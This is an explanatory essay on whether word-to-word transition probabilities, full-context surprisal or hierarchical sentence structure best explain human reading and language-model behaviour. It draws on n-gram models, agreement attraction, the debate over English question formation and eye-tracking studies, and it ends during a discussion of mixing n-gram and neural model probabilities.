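# Word-to-word probability and sentence structure in human reading and in language models

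## What do transition probability, surprisal and hierarchical structure mean?

In the sentence *The keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the verb is *are* because its subject, *the keys*, is plural. But the word just before the verb is *cabinet*, which English writers follow with *is* far more often than with *are*. A writer who chose the verb based only on the preceding word would write *The keys to the cabinet is*, a mistake most readers would notice.

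How they notice it is disputed in psycholinguistics, the study of how people produce and understand language. According to Slaats, Meyer and Martin (2024), researchers have for decades treated syntax either as a set of transitional probabilities between units or as a separate level of hierarchical structure, with little exchange between the two views. Researchers now have the same dispute about language models, which assign a probability to every possible next word and underlie today's chatbots.

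Two statistical claims are easily confused. One is that probabilities based on the last word or two explain what readers and models do. The other is that next-word probabilities based on everything so far explain it. The claims lead to different predictions after *The keys to the cabinet*, because *is* is more likely given only the last word, while *are* is more likely given the whole string.

### Word pairs and longer strings

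The transition probability of a word is its probability given only the word just before it. It is the same thing as bigram probability, a bigram being a string of two words. To estimate it, one counts how often the pair occurs in a large body of text and divides by the count of the pair's first word:

P(is | cabinet) = count of *cabinet is* ÷ count of *cabinet*

In *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) calculate transition probabilities from 9,332 sentences that people put to an old restaurant-information system. The word *I* occurred 2,533 times and *want* came next 827 times, so the transition probability of *want* after *I* was 0.33.

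An n-gram model predicts each word from the n−1 words before it. A unigram model uses only the word's overall frequency, a bigram model also uses the previous word, and a trigram model uses the previous two. Longer windows carry more information, but a text contains only a small fraction of the possible word sequences. Shakespeare's works contain about 885,000 words, while a vocabulary of 29,066 words allows some 844 million different pairs. Nearly all those pairs never occur, so a plain count gives them a probability of zero. But a pair may be missing only by chance, as when a corpus contains *ruby* and *slippers* but not *ruby slippers*. Modellers therefore smooth the counts by moving a little probability from sequences that appear in the text to sequences that don't.

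### Surprisal

Surprisal turns a probability into a quantity that grows as the word becomes less likely:

surprisal of a word = −log₂ P(word | context)

When the logarithm is base 2, surprisal is measured in bits. A word that was certain has a surprisal of zero, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. Whoever does the calculation chooses what counts as the context. The probabilities in this table are invented to show how much that choice can matter.

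| Context | P(*is*) | Surprisal of *is* | P(*are*) | Surprisal of *are* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *cabinet* alone | 0.12 | 3.06 bits | 0.01 | 6.64 bits |
| *The keys to the cabinet* | 0.005 | 7.64 bits | 0.10 | 3.32 bits |

The probabilities in a row do not add up to 1 because many other words could come next. After *cabinet* alone, *is* is twelve times as likely as *are*, but after the whole beginning of the sentence, which has a plural subject, *are* is twenty times as likely as *is*.

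Full-context surprisal is surprisal computed from all the preceding words, as in the lower row. Researchers cannot estimate it by counting, because most sentence beginnings longer than a few words are new. An older method is the cloze task, in which volunteers continue a sentence fragment and the share who supply a given word serves as its probability. This works for likely words, but van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, point out that measuring the tiny probabilities that matter in difficult sentences might take millions of volunteers. Researchers can instead use neural language models, which are networks that learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text and can draw on much more than the last few words.

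Average surprisal depends heavily on how much context a model has. Jurafsky and Martin report how well three n-gram models, built from 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, predicted another 1.5 million words of the paper. Converted to bits, their figures give an average surprisal per word of 9.9 for the unigram model, 7.4 for the bigram model and 6.8 for the trigram model. Adding the previous word therefore lowers the average by about 2.5 bits, and adding the word before that lowers it by only about 0.6 more. Wider context can still make a large difference. For a set of Spanish passages, *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) reports a mean surprisal of 7.48 bits when the neural model mGPT had only the previous three words, and 4.64 bits when it had the full context. Some of that gap may come from giving the model fragments that begin mid-sentence, but probably not all of it.

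### Constituents and trees

So far there has been no grammar in the example, only strings of words. Hierarchical structure is the grouping of words into phrases inside larger phrases. A constituent is a group of words that forms one unit in this grouping, and substitution is an easy test for it. The single word *they* can replace *the keys to the cabinet*, which gives *They are on the table*. Nothing can replace *cabinet are* in this way, because the two words, though neighbours, belong to different units. Linguists usually draw the grouping as a tree, but brackets carry the same information:

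[ [ The keys [ to [ the cabinet ] ] ] [ are [ on [ the table ] ] ] ]

Here *cabinet* sits two brackets deeper than *keys*. The word *keys* is the head of the subject, the word that determines whether the subject is singular or plural. The verb agrees with the head no matter how many words come between them. Some strings allow more than one grouping. Slaats and Martin (2025) give the example of *old men and women* in *What's Surprising About Surprisal*, where *old* may describe only the men or both the men and the women. The words and their order are the same either way, so the difference in meaning must come from the grouping.

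Processing is structure-sensitive when it depends on a word's place in the sentence's structure and not only on its neighbours. Subject-verb agreement is a common test of this. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, use the term attractor for a noun like *cabinet* in *The keys to the cabinet are*, which stands between subject and verb and differs from the subject in number. They also explain why a model that sees only a fixed number of preceding words can't always find the subject. A five-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, would catch the subject here because those four words are *keys to the cabinet*. Adding *old* before *cabinet* would push *keys* out of the window. In one of their examples, *The building on the far right that's quite old and run down is*, ten words separate the noun from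 its verb.

Sentences with attractors are rare in ordinary text. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) describes an analysis of Wikipedia in which 95% of subject–verb pairs had none. The crude rule "agree with the most recent noun" is therefore right at least 95% of the time, so a high overall score on agreement is very weak evidence that a reader or a program uses structure.

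Attractors affect people too. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) describes a 1991 experiment by Bock and Miller, in which speakers who had to continue *the key to the cabinets* often produced *are*. Psycholinguists call this agreement attraction, and the term also covers cases where a wrong verb is easier to read because it matches a nearby noun. Word-pair statistics may not be the cause. On one account, set out in *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026), people who reach a plural verb search their memory for a plural subject and sometimes retrieve the wrong noun. This account gives no special role to whether the noun is next to the verb.

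Researchers commonly test a language model's grammar with minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. They check whether the model gives the grammatical one the higher probability. The sentences need to be closely matched because a grammatical sentence can also be improbable. Slaats and Martin used a trigram model of Dutch to compute the surprisal of the noun in sentences of the form "There lay a … in the street". The correct singular *goudvis* (goldfish) had a surprisal of 15.4 bits, higher than the 14.9 bits of the plural *mannen* (men), which is ungrammatical there. But when the singular and plural of the same noun are compared, the grammatical singular has the lower surprisal. *Man* had 7.1 bits, compared with 14.9 for *mannen*, and *goudvis* had 15.4, compared with 21.9 for *goudvissen*.

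### How researchers measure reading

In self-paced reading, a sentence starts as a row of dashes. Each key press uncovers the next word and covers the previous one, and the time between presses is the reading time for that word. The method is simple enough to run over the internet. Its main drawback is that a hard word often slows reading on the words after it, an effect called spillover.

Eye tracking comes closer to ordinary reading. A fixation is a pause of the eyes on one spot before they jump to another. First-pass time, or gaze duration, runs from when the eyes first land on a word until they first leave it. A regression is an eye movement back to earlier words. Go-past time runs from when the eyes first land on a word until they move beyond it, so it includes any rereading. Suppose a reader looks at *is* for 220 milliseconds, goes back to *keys* for 180, returns to *is* for 150 and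 then moves on. The first-pass time for *is* is 220 milliseconds and the go-past time is 550.

Researchers often treat first-pass time as a sign of early processing, such as recognising the word, and regressions as a sign of later processing, such as fitting it into the sentence. *Prediction in reading*, a review by Wong, Reichle and Veldre (2024), found effects of predictability on both measures, as well as on skipping. We therefore can't assume that first-pass time reflects only prediction and regressions only structure.

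Long words and rare words take longer to read, and rare words also tend to have high surprisal. Researchers separate these effects with regression analysis, a statistical method unrelated to the eye movements called regressions. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) follows a common procedure. It starts with a baseline model that predicts reading time from a word's length, position and frequency. It then adds surprisal, with extra terms to allow for spillover, and compares how probable each model makes a set of reading times not used for fitting. The gain in log-likelihood, written ΔLL, measures what surprisal contributes beyond the baseline. The comparison uses held-out data because an extra predictor almost always improves the fit to the data used for fitting.

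The same method can compare any two predictors. A researcher can put full-context surprisal in the baseline and test whether adding transition probability improves the predictions, then swap the two. However, the predictors overlap heavily. Slaats and Martin trained one network on English film and television subtitles and another on the same sentences with the words within each sentence shuffled. Surprisals from the two networks still had a correlation of 0.91, which Slaats and Martin attributed largely to word frequency. If a study's baseline uses a poor measure of frequency, researchers could easily attribute a frequency effect to context or grammar.

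Slaats and Martin also think that comparisons between surprisal and structure are biased against structure. To measure structural difficulty, a researcher has to choose a theory of grammar and a theory of how readers apply it, and a mistake in either will weaken the predictor, whereas surprisal is computed directly from the text. This argument seems right to me, but only as a caution about null results. A structural predictor that adds nothing may be measuring the wrong structure.

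### Surprisal theory

Hale (2001), in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, proposed that the time a reader spends on a word is proportional to the word's surprisal. Hale's probabilities came from a probabilistic context-free grammar, which is a list of rules, such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", each with a probability. The parser applies these rules, keeps every analysis that fits the words so far, and adds up the probabilities of those analyses. A new word rules out some analyses, and its surprisal is the logarithm of the ratio of the old total to the new one.

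Hale's best-known illustration is *The horse raced past the barn fell*. This is a garden-path sentence, which means its beginning invites an analysis that a later word rules out. Here, *raced* looks like the main verb until the reader reaches *fell*. Surprisal calculated from a small grammar never rose above 1 bit in the first six words, then reached 5.9 bits at *fell*. Researchers dispute whether surprisal can fully account for how much people slow down in such sentences. Surprisal theory thus began as a theory about syntactic trees, and Hale notes that if a language model is sensitive to hierarchical structure, its surprisals will be too.

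In *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, Levy (2007; journal publication 2008) derived the same formula in a different way. Levy assumes that a reader assigns a probability to every structure the sentence might turn out to have. The difficulty of a word is how much it makes the reader revise those probabilities, measured by relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A new word rules out the structures that are incompatible with it. The remaining structures keep their relative proportions, so the probability of each is multiplied by 1 divided by the probability of the word. In the invented example, *are* had a probability of 0.10, so each remaining structure becomes ten times as probable. The relative entropy is therefore log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which equals the surprisal of *are*. The proof works for any kind of structure, provided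 that the context outside the sentence doesn't change while the reader takes in the word.

Levy calls the theory's strongest claim the "causal bottleneck". Grammar, meaning and the preceding text can all affect how hard a word is, but only through the word's probability. If two models' probabilities match for every word in every context, their predictions about difficulty also match, even if only one of the models uses syntax trees.

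For the same reason, the theory does not specify which model supplies the probabilities. The formula needs a probability for each word in its context, and any language model can provide one. Chen, Oralova and colleagues (2026), in *Text difficulty modulates the surprisal effect in self-paced reading*, applied it with four models: an n-gram model, a probabilistic context-free grammar, a neural network that explicitly represents phrase structure, and a Transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots. Because the theory allows any model, a good fit to reading times is limited evidence about how readers process sentences. Levy argues that bigram probability could predict reading times even if readers don't keep track of word pairs, because many grammars also make a word's probability depend on the word before it. By the same reasoning, a good fit for a Transformer is not evidence that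 readers understand sentences without building syntactic trees.

Surprisal theory predicts that each halving of a word's probability adds the same amount of reading time. Van Schijndel and Linzen cite an estimate of about 4 milliseconds per halving, or bit, in self-paced reading. At that rate, the invented full-context probabilities make *is* about 17 milliseconds slower than *are* after *The keys to the cabinet*, while the invented transition probabilities make *are* about 14 milliseconds slower than *is*. Not everyone accepts that the relation is logarithmic. Brothers and Kuperberg (2021) contrast it with a linear account, in which difficulty falls in a straight line as probability rises. On that account, a word with a probability of 0.01 would be barely easier to read than one with a probability of 0.0001, whereas in surprisal theory the two differ by more than six bits.

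### Rival positions, and three senses of "explain"

Some researchers hold that transition probabilities, or the probabilities of slightly longer strings, are enough to explain behaviour that looks grammatical. Others hold that prediction from the full context is enough, and that structure matters only because it affects the probability of the next word. A third view is that building structure takes additional effort. Levy describes a family of theories in which some structures demand more of a scarce resource, usually memory. On these theories, linking *are* back to *keys* could take effort even for a reader who fully expected *are*. Both prediction and structure building may also be involved. Slaats and Martin propose that a surprising word can signal that a new phrase is starting, while a separate process puts the phrase together.

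Part of the disagreement is about the word "explain". In the weakest sense of the word, surprisal explains reading times if it correlates with them. Plenty of evidence shows that it does, but word frequency also correlates with reading times, and there is evidence that transition probability does too.

A more demanding sense is that once surprisal is in the analysis, no other measure of context or structure improves the prediction. Levy's bottleneck is a claim of this kind. Evidence that structure still added to reading difficulty after every control for surprisal would count against it. But researchers can observe only a language model's probabilities, not the reader's own, so a defender of the theory can always answer that a better model would have accounted for the remaining effect.

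The strongest sense is that computing surprisal is the mechanism by which the mind understands a sentence. Neither of the weaker senses implies this, and Slaats and Martin reject it. They imagine a visitor to a country with an unfamiliar language who walks past the same three-word sign every day. After a while the visitor can predict the third word from the first two but still doesn't know what the sign means.

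## How much grammatical structure can be recovered from word-to-word statistics?

A good deal of phrase structure shows up in counts of adjacent words because people use the same phrases again and again. Medical writers treat *sickle cell* as a unit and put it before *anemia*, *disease*, *trait* or *patients*. The word after *sickle* is therefore nearly always *cell*, while the word after *sickle cell* depends on what the writer is discussing. Earlier words in a phrase narrow down the next one, but many more words can follow the end of a phrase because the next word belongs to another unit.

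In Language Log's *Latent trees* (2025), the linguist Mark Liberman writes that constituent structure is implicit in the statistics of word sequences, at least if the process that produced the sequences was sensitive to constituents. In that case, the statistics are evidence about the people who wrote the text, but they don't show whether a reader or a program that learns from the text also builds phrases.

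### Finding boundaries

In 1955 the linguist Zellig Harris published a procedure for finding the boundaries between morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, using only sequences of speech sounds. At each point in an utterance, Harris counted the different sounds that could come next in utterances with the same beginning. In Harris's transcription, *he's* has four sounds, and the counts after them are 9, 14, 29 and 29. The two counts of 29 mark the ends of *he* and *'s*. If the utterance continues as *He's clever*, the count falls to 11 after the first sound of *clever* and to 7 after the second. The procedure makes some mistakes. In *The silo walls were up*, it finds a boundary in the middle of *silo* because many utterances begin with *The sigh*.

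Harris counted the different sounds that ever come next, given everything since the start of the utterance, and ignored how often each one does. A passage that Liberman quotes is therefore loose in describing this as effectively calculating transition probabilities. Because the count depends on more than the preceding sound, Harris's method fits the claim about full context better than the claim about neighbouring pairs.

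In a 1996 experiment on eight-month-old infants, Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport studied true transition probabilities between syllables. They played 24 infants two minutes of synthetic speech made up of four nonsense words, such as *bidaku* and *padoti*, in random order, with no pauses or changes of stress. Within a word, the probability of the next syllable was 1. At the end of a word, it dropped to about 0.33, because any of the other three words could follow. The infants then heard some of the words, and the same syllables in orders that had never occurred in the speech. They listened to the new orders for 8.85 seconds on average and to the words for 7.97 seconds, which suggests that they could tell the two apart.

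A second experiment gave 24 other infants a harder test with a similar language. It compared words with "part-words", made of the last syllable of one word and the first two of another. The infants had heard the part-words too, but less often than the words. They still listened longer to the part-words, for 7.60 seconds compared with 6.77 for the words. The differences in both experiments were under a second but statistically significant.

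In such a language, syllable pairs with a higher transition probability are also more frequent. Each word occurred about 45 times in the first experiment, so each syllable pair within a word did too, while each pair across a word boundary occurred only about 15 times. A follow-up by the same team, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, found that the infants used transition probability. In *Statistical learning*, a review of the thirty years since, Aslin and Saffran (2025) add that learners can also use pair frequency. They argue that infants must have biases or earlier knowledge that restrict what they track, because one could compute an unlimited number of statistics from speech. For instance, an infant who has already found some words can start to track sequences of words.

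Swingley (2005), in *Statistical clustering and the contents of the infant vocabulary*, calculated that this method of grouping syllables that tend to occur together could also yield actual words of English and Dutch. But finding words is a much smaller task than finding grammar. The infants' artificial language was a string of units with no larger phrases, so their success shows that they can find boundaries, but not whether they can find phrase structure.

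### Grouping words by counting pairs

Liberman's own demonstration does recover a small tree. A three-word phrase such as *sickle cell anemia* can be grouped in two ways, as [*sickle cell*] *anemia* or *sickle* [*cell anemia*]. Liberman counted adjacent pairs in about a billion words of Medline, a database of medical literature. *Sickle cell* occurs 10,561 times and *cell anemia* 2,422 times. Grouping the more frequent pair gives [*sickle cell*] *anemia*, which is correct. In *rat bile duct*, *rat bile* occurs 203 times and *bile duct* 22,366 times, so the result is *rat* [*bile duct*]. Liberman lists eight phrases, some with adjectives, and the rule groups all eight correctly.

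Eight chosen examples can't show how often the rule works. Nakov and Hearst (2005), in *Search Engine Statistics Beyond the n-gram*, tested it on 430 three-noun phrases from Medline, using counts from web searches. It grouped 87.0% of them correctly, while always grouping the first two words would have scored 84.0%. On 244 phrases from an encyclopedia, the pair counts scored 75.0% and the fixed rule 66.8%. So adjacent counts carry information about grouping, but on these phrases they improved on the fixed rule by only about three and eight percentage points.

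Lauer (1995), in *Corpus Statistics Meet the Noun Compound*, gives one reason why statistics on adjacent words don't do better. In *calcium ion exchange*, both *calcium ion* and *ion exchange* are normal phrases, and there is no reason to expect the first to be more frequent. The right grouping depends on whether *calcium* describes the ions or the exchange. Lauer therefore compared how strongly the first noun is associated with the second and with the third. On the same 244 encyclopedia phrases, this comparison scored 77.5%, while comparing the two adjacent pairs scored 68.9%. Both methods used associations between thesaurus categories instead of individual words, because most pairs of nouns are too rare to count.

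Lauer's better method is still statistical and still learns from unannotated text. It works better because it estimates which word modifies which, a matter of structure, while the adjacent-pair method measures only how common neighbouring pairs are. Nakov and Hearst raised the encyclopedia score to 89.3% by adding more clues, including hyphens and paraphrases. For example, a writer who paraphrases *brain stem cells* as *stem cells in the brain* shows that *stem* and *cells* belong together. Ordinary text evidently contains much more information about phrases than counts of adjacent words capture.

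### *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously*

Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that statistics of this kind could not distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences at all. The argument used two strings:

1. *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.*
2. *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.*

Neither string, nor any part of either, was likely to have occurred in English before. Chomsky concluded that any statistical model would have to rule out both on the same grounds, even though the first is grammatical, if nonsensical, and the second is ungrammatical.

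Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, pointed out an unstated assumption in this argument, namely that a statistical model must give a probability of zero to whatever it hasn't seen. That is true of plain counts. It is false of smoothed counts, and Pereira notes that one of the earliest smoothing methods appeared in print before Chomsky's attack. Smoothing alone might still give the two strings similar probabilities, so Pereira used a bigram model with word classes. The model reaches the next word through one of 16 classes:

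P(next word | previous word) = sum over classes of P(class | previous word) × P(next word | class)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *green* leads to a certain class with a probability of 0.5, and that *ideas* makes up a thousandth of that class. This class alone gives *ideas* a probability of 0.0005 after *green*, even if the two words never occurred together in training. The classes also make the model much smaller. For Shakespeare's vocabulary, the two tables in the formula together have fewer than a million entries, while a table of all word pairs would have about 844 million. The training procedure finds a set of classes that makes the training text probable, so nobody has to specify them in advance.

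After training on newspaper text, the model gave Chomsky's first string about 200,000 times the probability of the second. This refutes the claim that any statistical model must treat the two alike. Pereira claims only that the model meets Chomsky's "particular challenge", which is not a hard one. The second string is the first in reverse, so a model can favour the first just by learning that words like *green* tend to come before words like *ideas*. The model's classes roughly correspond to parts of speech, but they do not group words into phrases, and each prediction still depends on only one preceding word.

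People can also recognise grammatical strings whose word pairs are all new to them. In *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously Revisited*, Reali, Dale and Christiansen (2005) trained volunteers on an artificial grammar and then tested them on grammatical sequences in which no pair had appeared during training. The volunteers succeeded, so they can't have relied on simple counts of which items occur together. This rules out only the crudest statistical account, since Pereira's model doesn't rely on such counts either. Decades into the wider dispute, Lau, Clark and Lappin (2017) proposed that the probabilities of word strings could be the basis of a theory of grammar. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, returned to Chomsky's sentence in reply.

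### The dispute over English questions

A more demanding test concerns questions such as these, in which an asterisk marks an ungrammatical sentence:

1. *Is the nurse who is tired drinking coffee?*
2. \**Is the nurse who tired is drinking coffee?*

The corresponding statement is *The nurse who is tired is drinking coffee*. A speaker turns it into a question by moving the *is* of the main clause to the front. A rule that moved the first *is* would work for simple sentences but would produce the second question here. Chomsky held that children get this right even though they may hardly ever hear such questions. This is a standard example of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, according to which children hear too little language to learn grammar from it, so some knowledge of grammar must be innate.

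Reali and Christiansen (2003), in *Reappraising Poverty of Stimulus Argument*, asked whether word pairs could supply the missing evidence. They trained n-gram models on 10,082 sentences that nine mothers had spoken to children between 13 and 21 months old. None of the sentences was a question of the type at issue. They then tested the models on 100 pairs of questions, each with a grammatical and an ungrammatical version. The bigram model gave the grammatical version the higher probability in 95 pairs, and the trigram model did so in 92. In the fuller study, *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus* (2005), the bigram model scored 96%. Reali and Christiansen concluded that speech to children contains enough indirect evidence to distinguish grammatical questions from ungrammatical ones.

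Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment with 9,643 utterances from the same recordings and 100 new pairs of questions. The bigram model got 87 right. To find out where the evidence came from, they compared the word pairs within the sentences. *Is the little boy who is crying hurt?* and its ungrammatical version \**Is the little boy who crying is hurt?* each contain only three word pairs that the other lacks. The table gives the model's probability for each pair, multiplied by 100,000.

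| Version | First differing pair | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | *who is*: 134.84 | *is crying*: 0.04 | *crying hurt*: 0.03 |
| Ungrammatical | *who crying*: 0.04 | *crying is*: 7.18 | *is hurt*: 0.03 |

Each figure is the average of the pair's transition probability and the overall frequency of its second word. If a pair never occurs in the training text, its value depends only on the frequency of the second word, so *is crying* and *who crying* get the same value and cancel out, as do *crying hurt* and *is hurt*. The remaining pairs are *who is* and *crying is*. Both end in *is*, but *who is* occurs 12 times in the recordings and *crying is* never does. The grammatical question therefore gets a probability about 19 times as high as the ungrammatical one.

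Every grammatical question in the test contained *who is* or *that is*, because Reali and Christiansen had built all of them on one pattern. Kam and colleagues traced 80 of their model's 87 successes to those two pairs. In the recordings, they found that all 12 cases of *who is* came from questions like *Who is in there?*, and all 23 cases of *that is* came from statements like *That is a rose*. None came from a relative clause like *who is crying*, which is how the test questions used them. The model succeeded because English happens to use *who* and *that* in relative clauses as well as in these simpler sentences.

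To confirm this, Kam and colleagues changed the materials in several ways. First they relabelled *who* and *that* where these words introduce a relative clause, as if English had distinct forms for them, as Finnish and Hebrew do. Then they replaced the same words with *the*. Next they tested other kinds of question in unmodified English, and finally they tested Dutch, using a new set of recordings.

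| Test | Right | Wrong | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Relative *who* and *that* relabelled | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| Relative *who* and *that* replaced by *the* | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| *Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?* | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| *Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?* | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Dutch questions (40 pairs) | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

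The ties make some of these results look worse than they are. A tie means that none of the relevant word pairs occurred in the rather small training text, and the model was right in 35 of the 50 wagon questions that were not tied. A child hears far more speech than the training text contains, although Kam and colleagues cite later work in which larger collections, including speech to older children, improved the results only modestly. The model failed most clearly on the questions with *does*, where there were no ties and it was right about half the time, as it would have been by guessing.

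Kam and colleagues consider a possible defense of the original result, that shared word forms help children, who might apply what they know about *who* in questions to relative clauses. But children who confused the two kinds of *who* and *that* should also make other mistakes, such as *Hug the boy this is crying*, and Kam and colleagues know of no evidence that they do. Their experiments show that a bigram model trained on this amount of speech doesn't learn the general pattern. They leave open whether a more powerful statistical learner would.

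A high score can thus come from a cue unrelated to the grammar being tested, and the same concern applies to the grammar tests that researchers now give to language models. Kodner, Caplan and Yang, in *Another model not for the learning of language*, found a similar problem with a grammar-learning program from 2022. Its developers had compared the 25 most probable strings from each learned grammar with those in the data. Under the same scoring, a plain trigram model did well on several languages and sometimes beat the program. Kodner and colleagues also object that a program can produce the right strings with the wrong structure. *They are flying airplanes*, like *old men and women*, has two structures, and a list of acceptable strings doesn't distinguish between them.

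### The limit of a fixed window

More training text would help with many of the cases above. There is also a limit that no amount of text removes. Take any n-gram model and put a phrase *w* of at least n−1 words, enough to fill its window, between a subject and its verb. For the verb *are*, the model then gives

P(*are* | *The key w*) = P(*are* | last n−1 words of *w*) = P(*are* | *The keys w*)

The subject is outside the model's window, so the model makes the same prediction whether the subject is singular or plural. If *w* is *to the cabinet in the hall*, which is six words long, this is true of every model up to a seven-gram. Adding *of the house* makes it true of every model up to a ten-gram. A model with a larger n fails in the same way if the phrase is long enough.

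Suppose a test includes each sentence once with *key* and once with *keys*, and scores the model on whether it gives the correct verb, *is* or *are*, the higher probability. The model must rank the two verbs the same way both times, so, ties aside, it scores exactly 50%. Smoothing and Pereira's classes don't change this, because they too depend only on words inside the window. Such a model can still do well on ordinary text, where most verbs are close to their subjects.

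Defenders of simple models often reply that people have limits too. The rules that allow *The cat that the dog chased ran away* also allow *The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died*, but most readers lose track of the second sentence. English grammar seems to allow such nesting to any depth, and Chomsky used this in the 1950s to argue that no device with a finite memory could generate all and only the sentences of English. But if readers fail after two or three levels, a theory of actual reading need not explain how they would manage ten. The usual answer is that readers can often work out such a sentence with time and a pencil, which suggests that they know the rule but run short of memory when applying it.

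The reply has some merit, but it supports models with limited memory rather than models with a fixed window. A device that stores a single fact, such as "the subject is plural", can get the verb right after any number of words. It fails only when it must store several subjects at once, which is roughly where people fail too. An n-gram model fails when the subject is too far from the verb, even if there is only one subject. People have little trouble linking a subject to its verb across ten words, as in the earlier sentence about the building on the far right. They do make attraction errors, but they don't guess at random once the subject is more than a few words back.

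### Why ordinary text can't settle the matter

Word-pair statistics recover many word boundaries, some groupings of nouns, and enough about word classes to reject a reversed sentence, but they miss relations that extend beyond the window. Transition probabilities also tend to be low where phrases end, which is a problem for reading researchers because a measure of either is partly a measure of the other.

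Suppose that readers of *sickle cell anemia* read *cell* quickly and slow down at *anemia*. This could be because *sickle cell* is a complete unit and attaching the next noun to it takes time, or because *anemia* is less predictable after *cell* than *cell* is after *sickle*. Recording more readers of the same phrase will not show which explanation is right. Showing that reading times in ordinary text correlate with transition probability, or with phrase boundaries, is not enough either, since each correlation could arise from the other factor. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher must control for one measure while testing the other, or choose sentences in which the two lead to different predictions, as they do at the verb after *The keys to the cabinet*.

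## Do readers respond to how often one word follows another?

In English, *confusion* follows *avoid* more often than *discovery* does. McDonald and Shillcock, in *Lexical statistics, predictability, and eye movements*, used such pairs to test whether transition probability affects reading when the words are otherwise alike. Volunteers read *One way to avoid confusion is to make the changes during vacation*, or the same sentence with *discovery*, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The two nouns had about the same length and frequency, and a separate group had rated the two versions equally plausible. The transition probabilities came from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English.

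Readers' first fixation on the noun was shorter when its transition probability was high. The difference emerged at about 150 milliseconds, roughly as early as the effect of word frequency. A second experiment, which compared pairs like *preside over* and *preside from*, gave the same result. But transition probability did not affect how often readers skipped the noun, and according to Wong and colleagues, the advantage did not extend to first-pass time.

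McDonald and Shillcock's *Eye Movements Reveal the On-Line Computation of Lexical Probabilities During Reading* (2003), the published report of these experiments, explains the effect with a Bayesian model. The model starts from how common a word is overall and adjusts for how often it follows the previous word. The same researchers analysed a corpus of eye movements in a second paper that year. Goodkind and Bicknell note in *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal* (2021) that transition probability predicted both first fixations and first-pass times in that analysis.

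### Word pairs or overall predictability?

Frisson, Rayner and Pickering objected in 2005 that two sentences can be equally plausible without being equally predictable. Wong and colleagues describe the evidence for this objection. In the original experiment, the likely nouns had a cloze probability of 0.08 and the unlikely ones 0.008. Both figures are low, but the first is ten times the second, so readers may have been responding to the whole sentence and not to the verb alone.

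Frisson and colleagues put the same verbs and nouns into neutral sentences and into sentences that made the noun easier to guess. Cloze probability affected first fixations, and transition probability affected first-pass time. But the nouns with high transition probability also had higher cloze probabilities in both kinds of sentence, so the effect on first-pass time could have come from overall predictability. When they controlled for cloze probability in a further experiment, the effect of transition probability was no longer significant.

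How far this undermines the original result depends on how probability relates to reading time. If the relation is linear, a difference of about seven percentage points should hardly matter and is a poor explanation for the original effect. The objection is strongest if surprisal theory is right, because a tenfold difference is then 3.3 bits, or about 13 milliseconds at the 4 milliseconds per bit estimated for self-paced reading. The last experiment is also a null result, and Wong and colleagues cite two studies with contrary evidence, though they side with Frisson and colleagues overall. *Conditional co-occurrence probability acts like frequency in predicting fixation durations* (2008) reached a similar conclusion about a related measure taken from internet data, which added little to the fit of a regression.

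Cloze probability is itself a rough measure of what readers expect. *Language Models Explain Word Reading Times Better Than Empirical Predictability* (Hofmann, Remus and colleagues, 2022) compared it with three language models on English and German eye-tracking data. The three were a trigram model, a topic model that learns which words tend to appear in the same documents, and a recurrent neural network that used all the preceding words in the sentence. All three correlated more closely with reading times than cloze probability did. An experiment that controls for cloze probability can therefore leave some full-context predictability uncontrolled. The result doesn't show that readers track word pairs, because the trigram model's probabilities overlap with the network's.

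### Word pairs on top of full-context surprisal

Several earlier studies had found an effect of bigram probability even when the analysis included surprisal. Goodkind and Bicknell argue that those results prove little, because the surprisals came from probabilistic context-free grammars. Such a grammar can learn that a verb is likely after a noun, but not that *meowed* is likely after *cat*. Bigram probability may have had an effect only because it carried information about particular words that the grammar lacked.

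They used a much better language model, which combined a neural network with a five-gram model and was trained on about 800 million words of news. Its perplexity on their reading materials was about 73, which corresponds to an average surprisal of 6.2 bits per word. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of that average, so lower perplexity means better prediction. The reading data came from the Dundee Corpus, in which ten people read editorials from *The Independent*. After exclusions, 289,726 first-pass reading times remained.

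The baseline regression predicted each reading time from the word's full-context surprisal, frequency, length and position, along with properties of the previous word. Adding the word's bigram probability improved the prediction, as did adding its trigram probability in a separate analysis. A second set of analyses allowed the effect of surprisal to be nonlinear. In these, the trigram effect remained significant but the bigram effect did not (p = 0.09).

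No language model is perfect, and these additions might only have corrected the network's mistakes. To test this, Goodkind and Bicknell worked out how much correction would help to predict the text itself. They mixed the network with an n-gram model by taking a weighted average of log probabilities:

log P_mix(word) = γ log P_n-gram(word) + (1 − γ) log P_full(word) − log Z

Each model uses its own context, and γ is the n-gram model's weight, between 0 and 1. The weighted averages do not produce probabilities that add up to 1, so dividing by Z rescales them. Z is the sum of the unscaled probabilities over the whole vocabulary, recalculated for each context.

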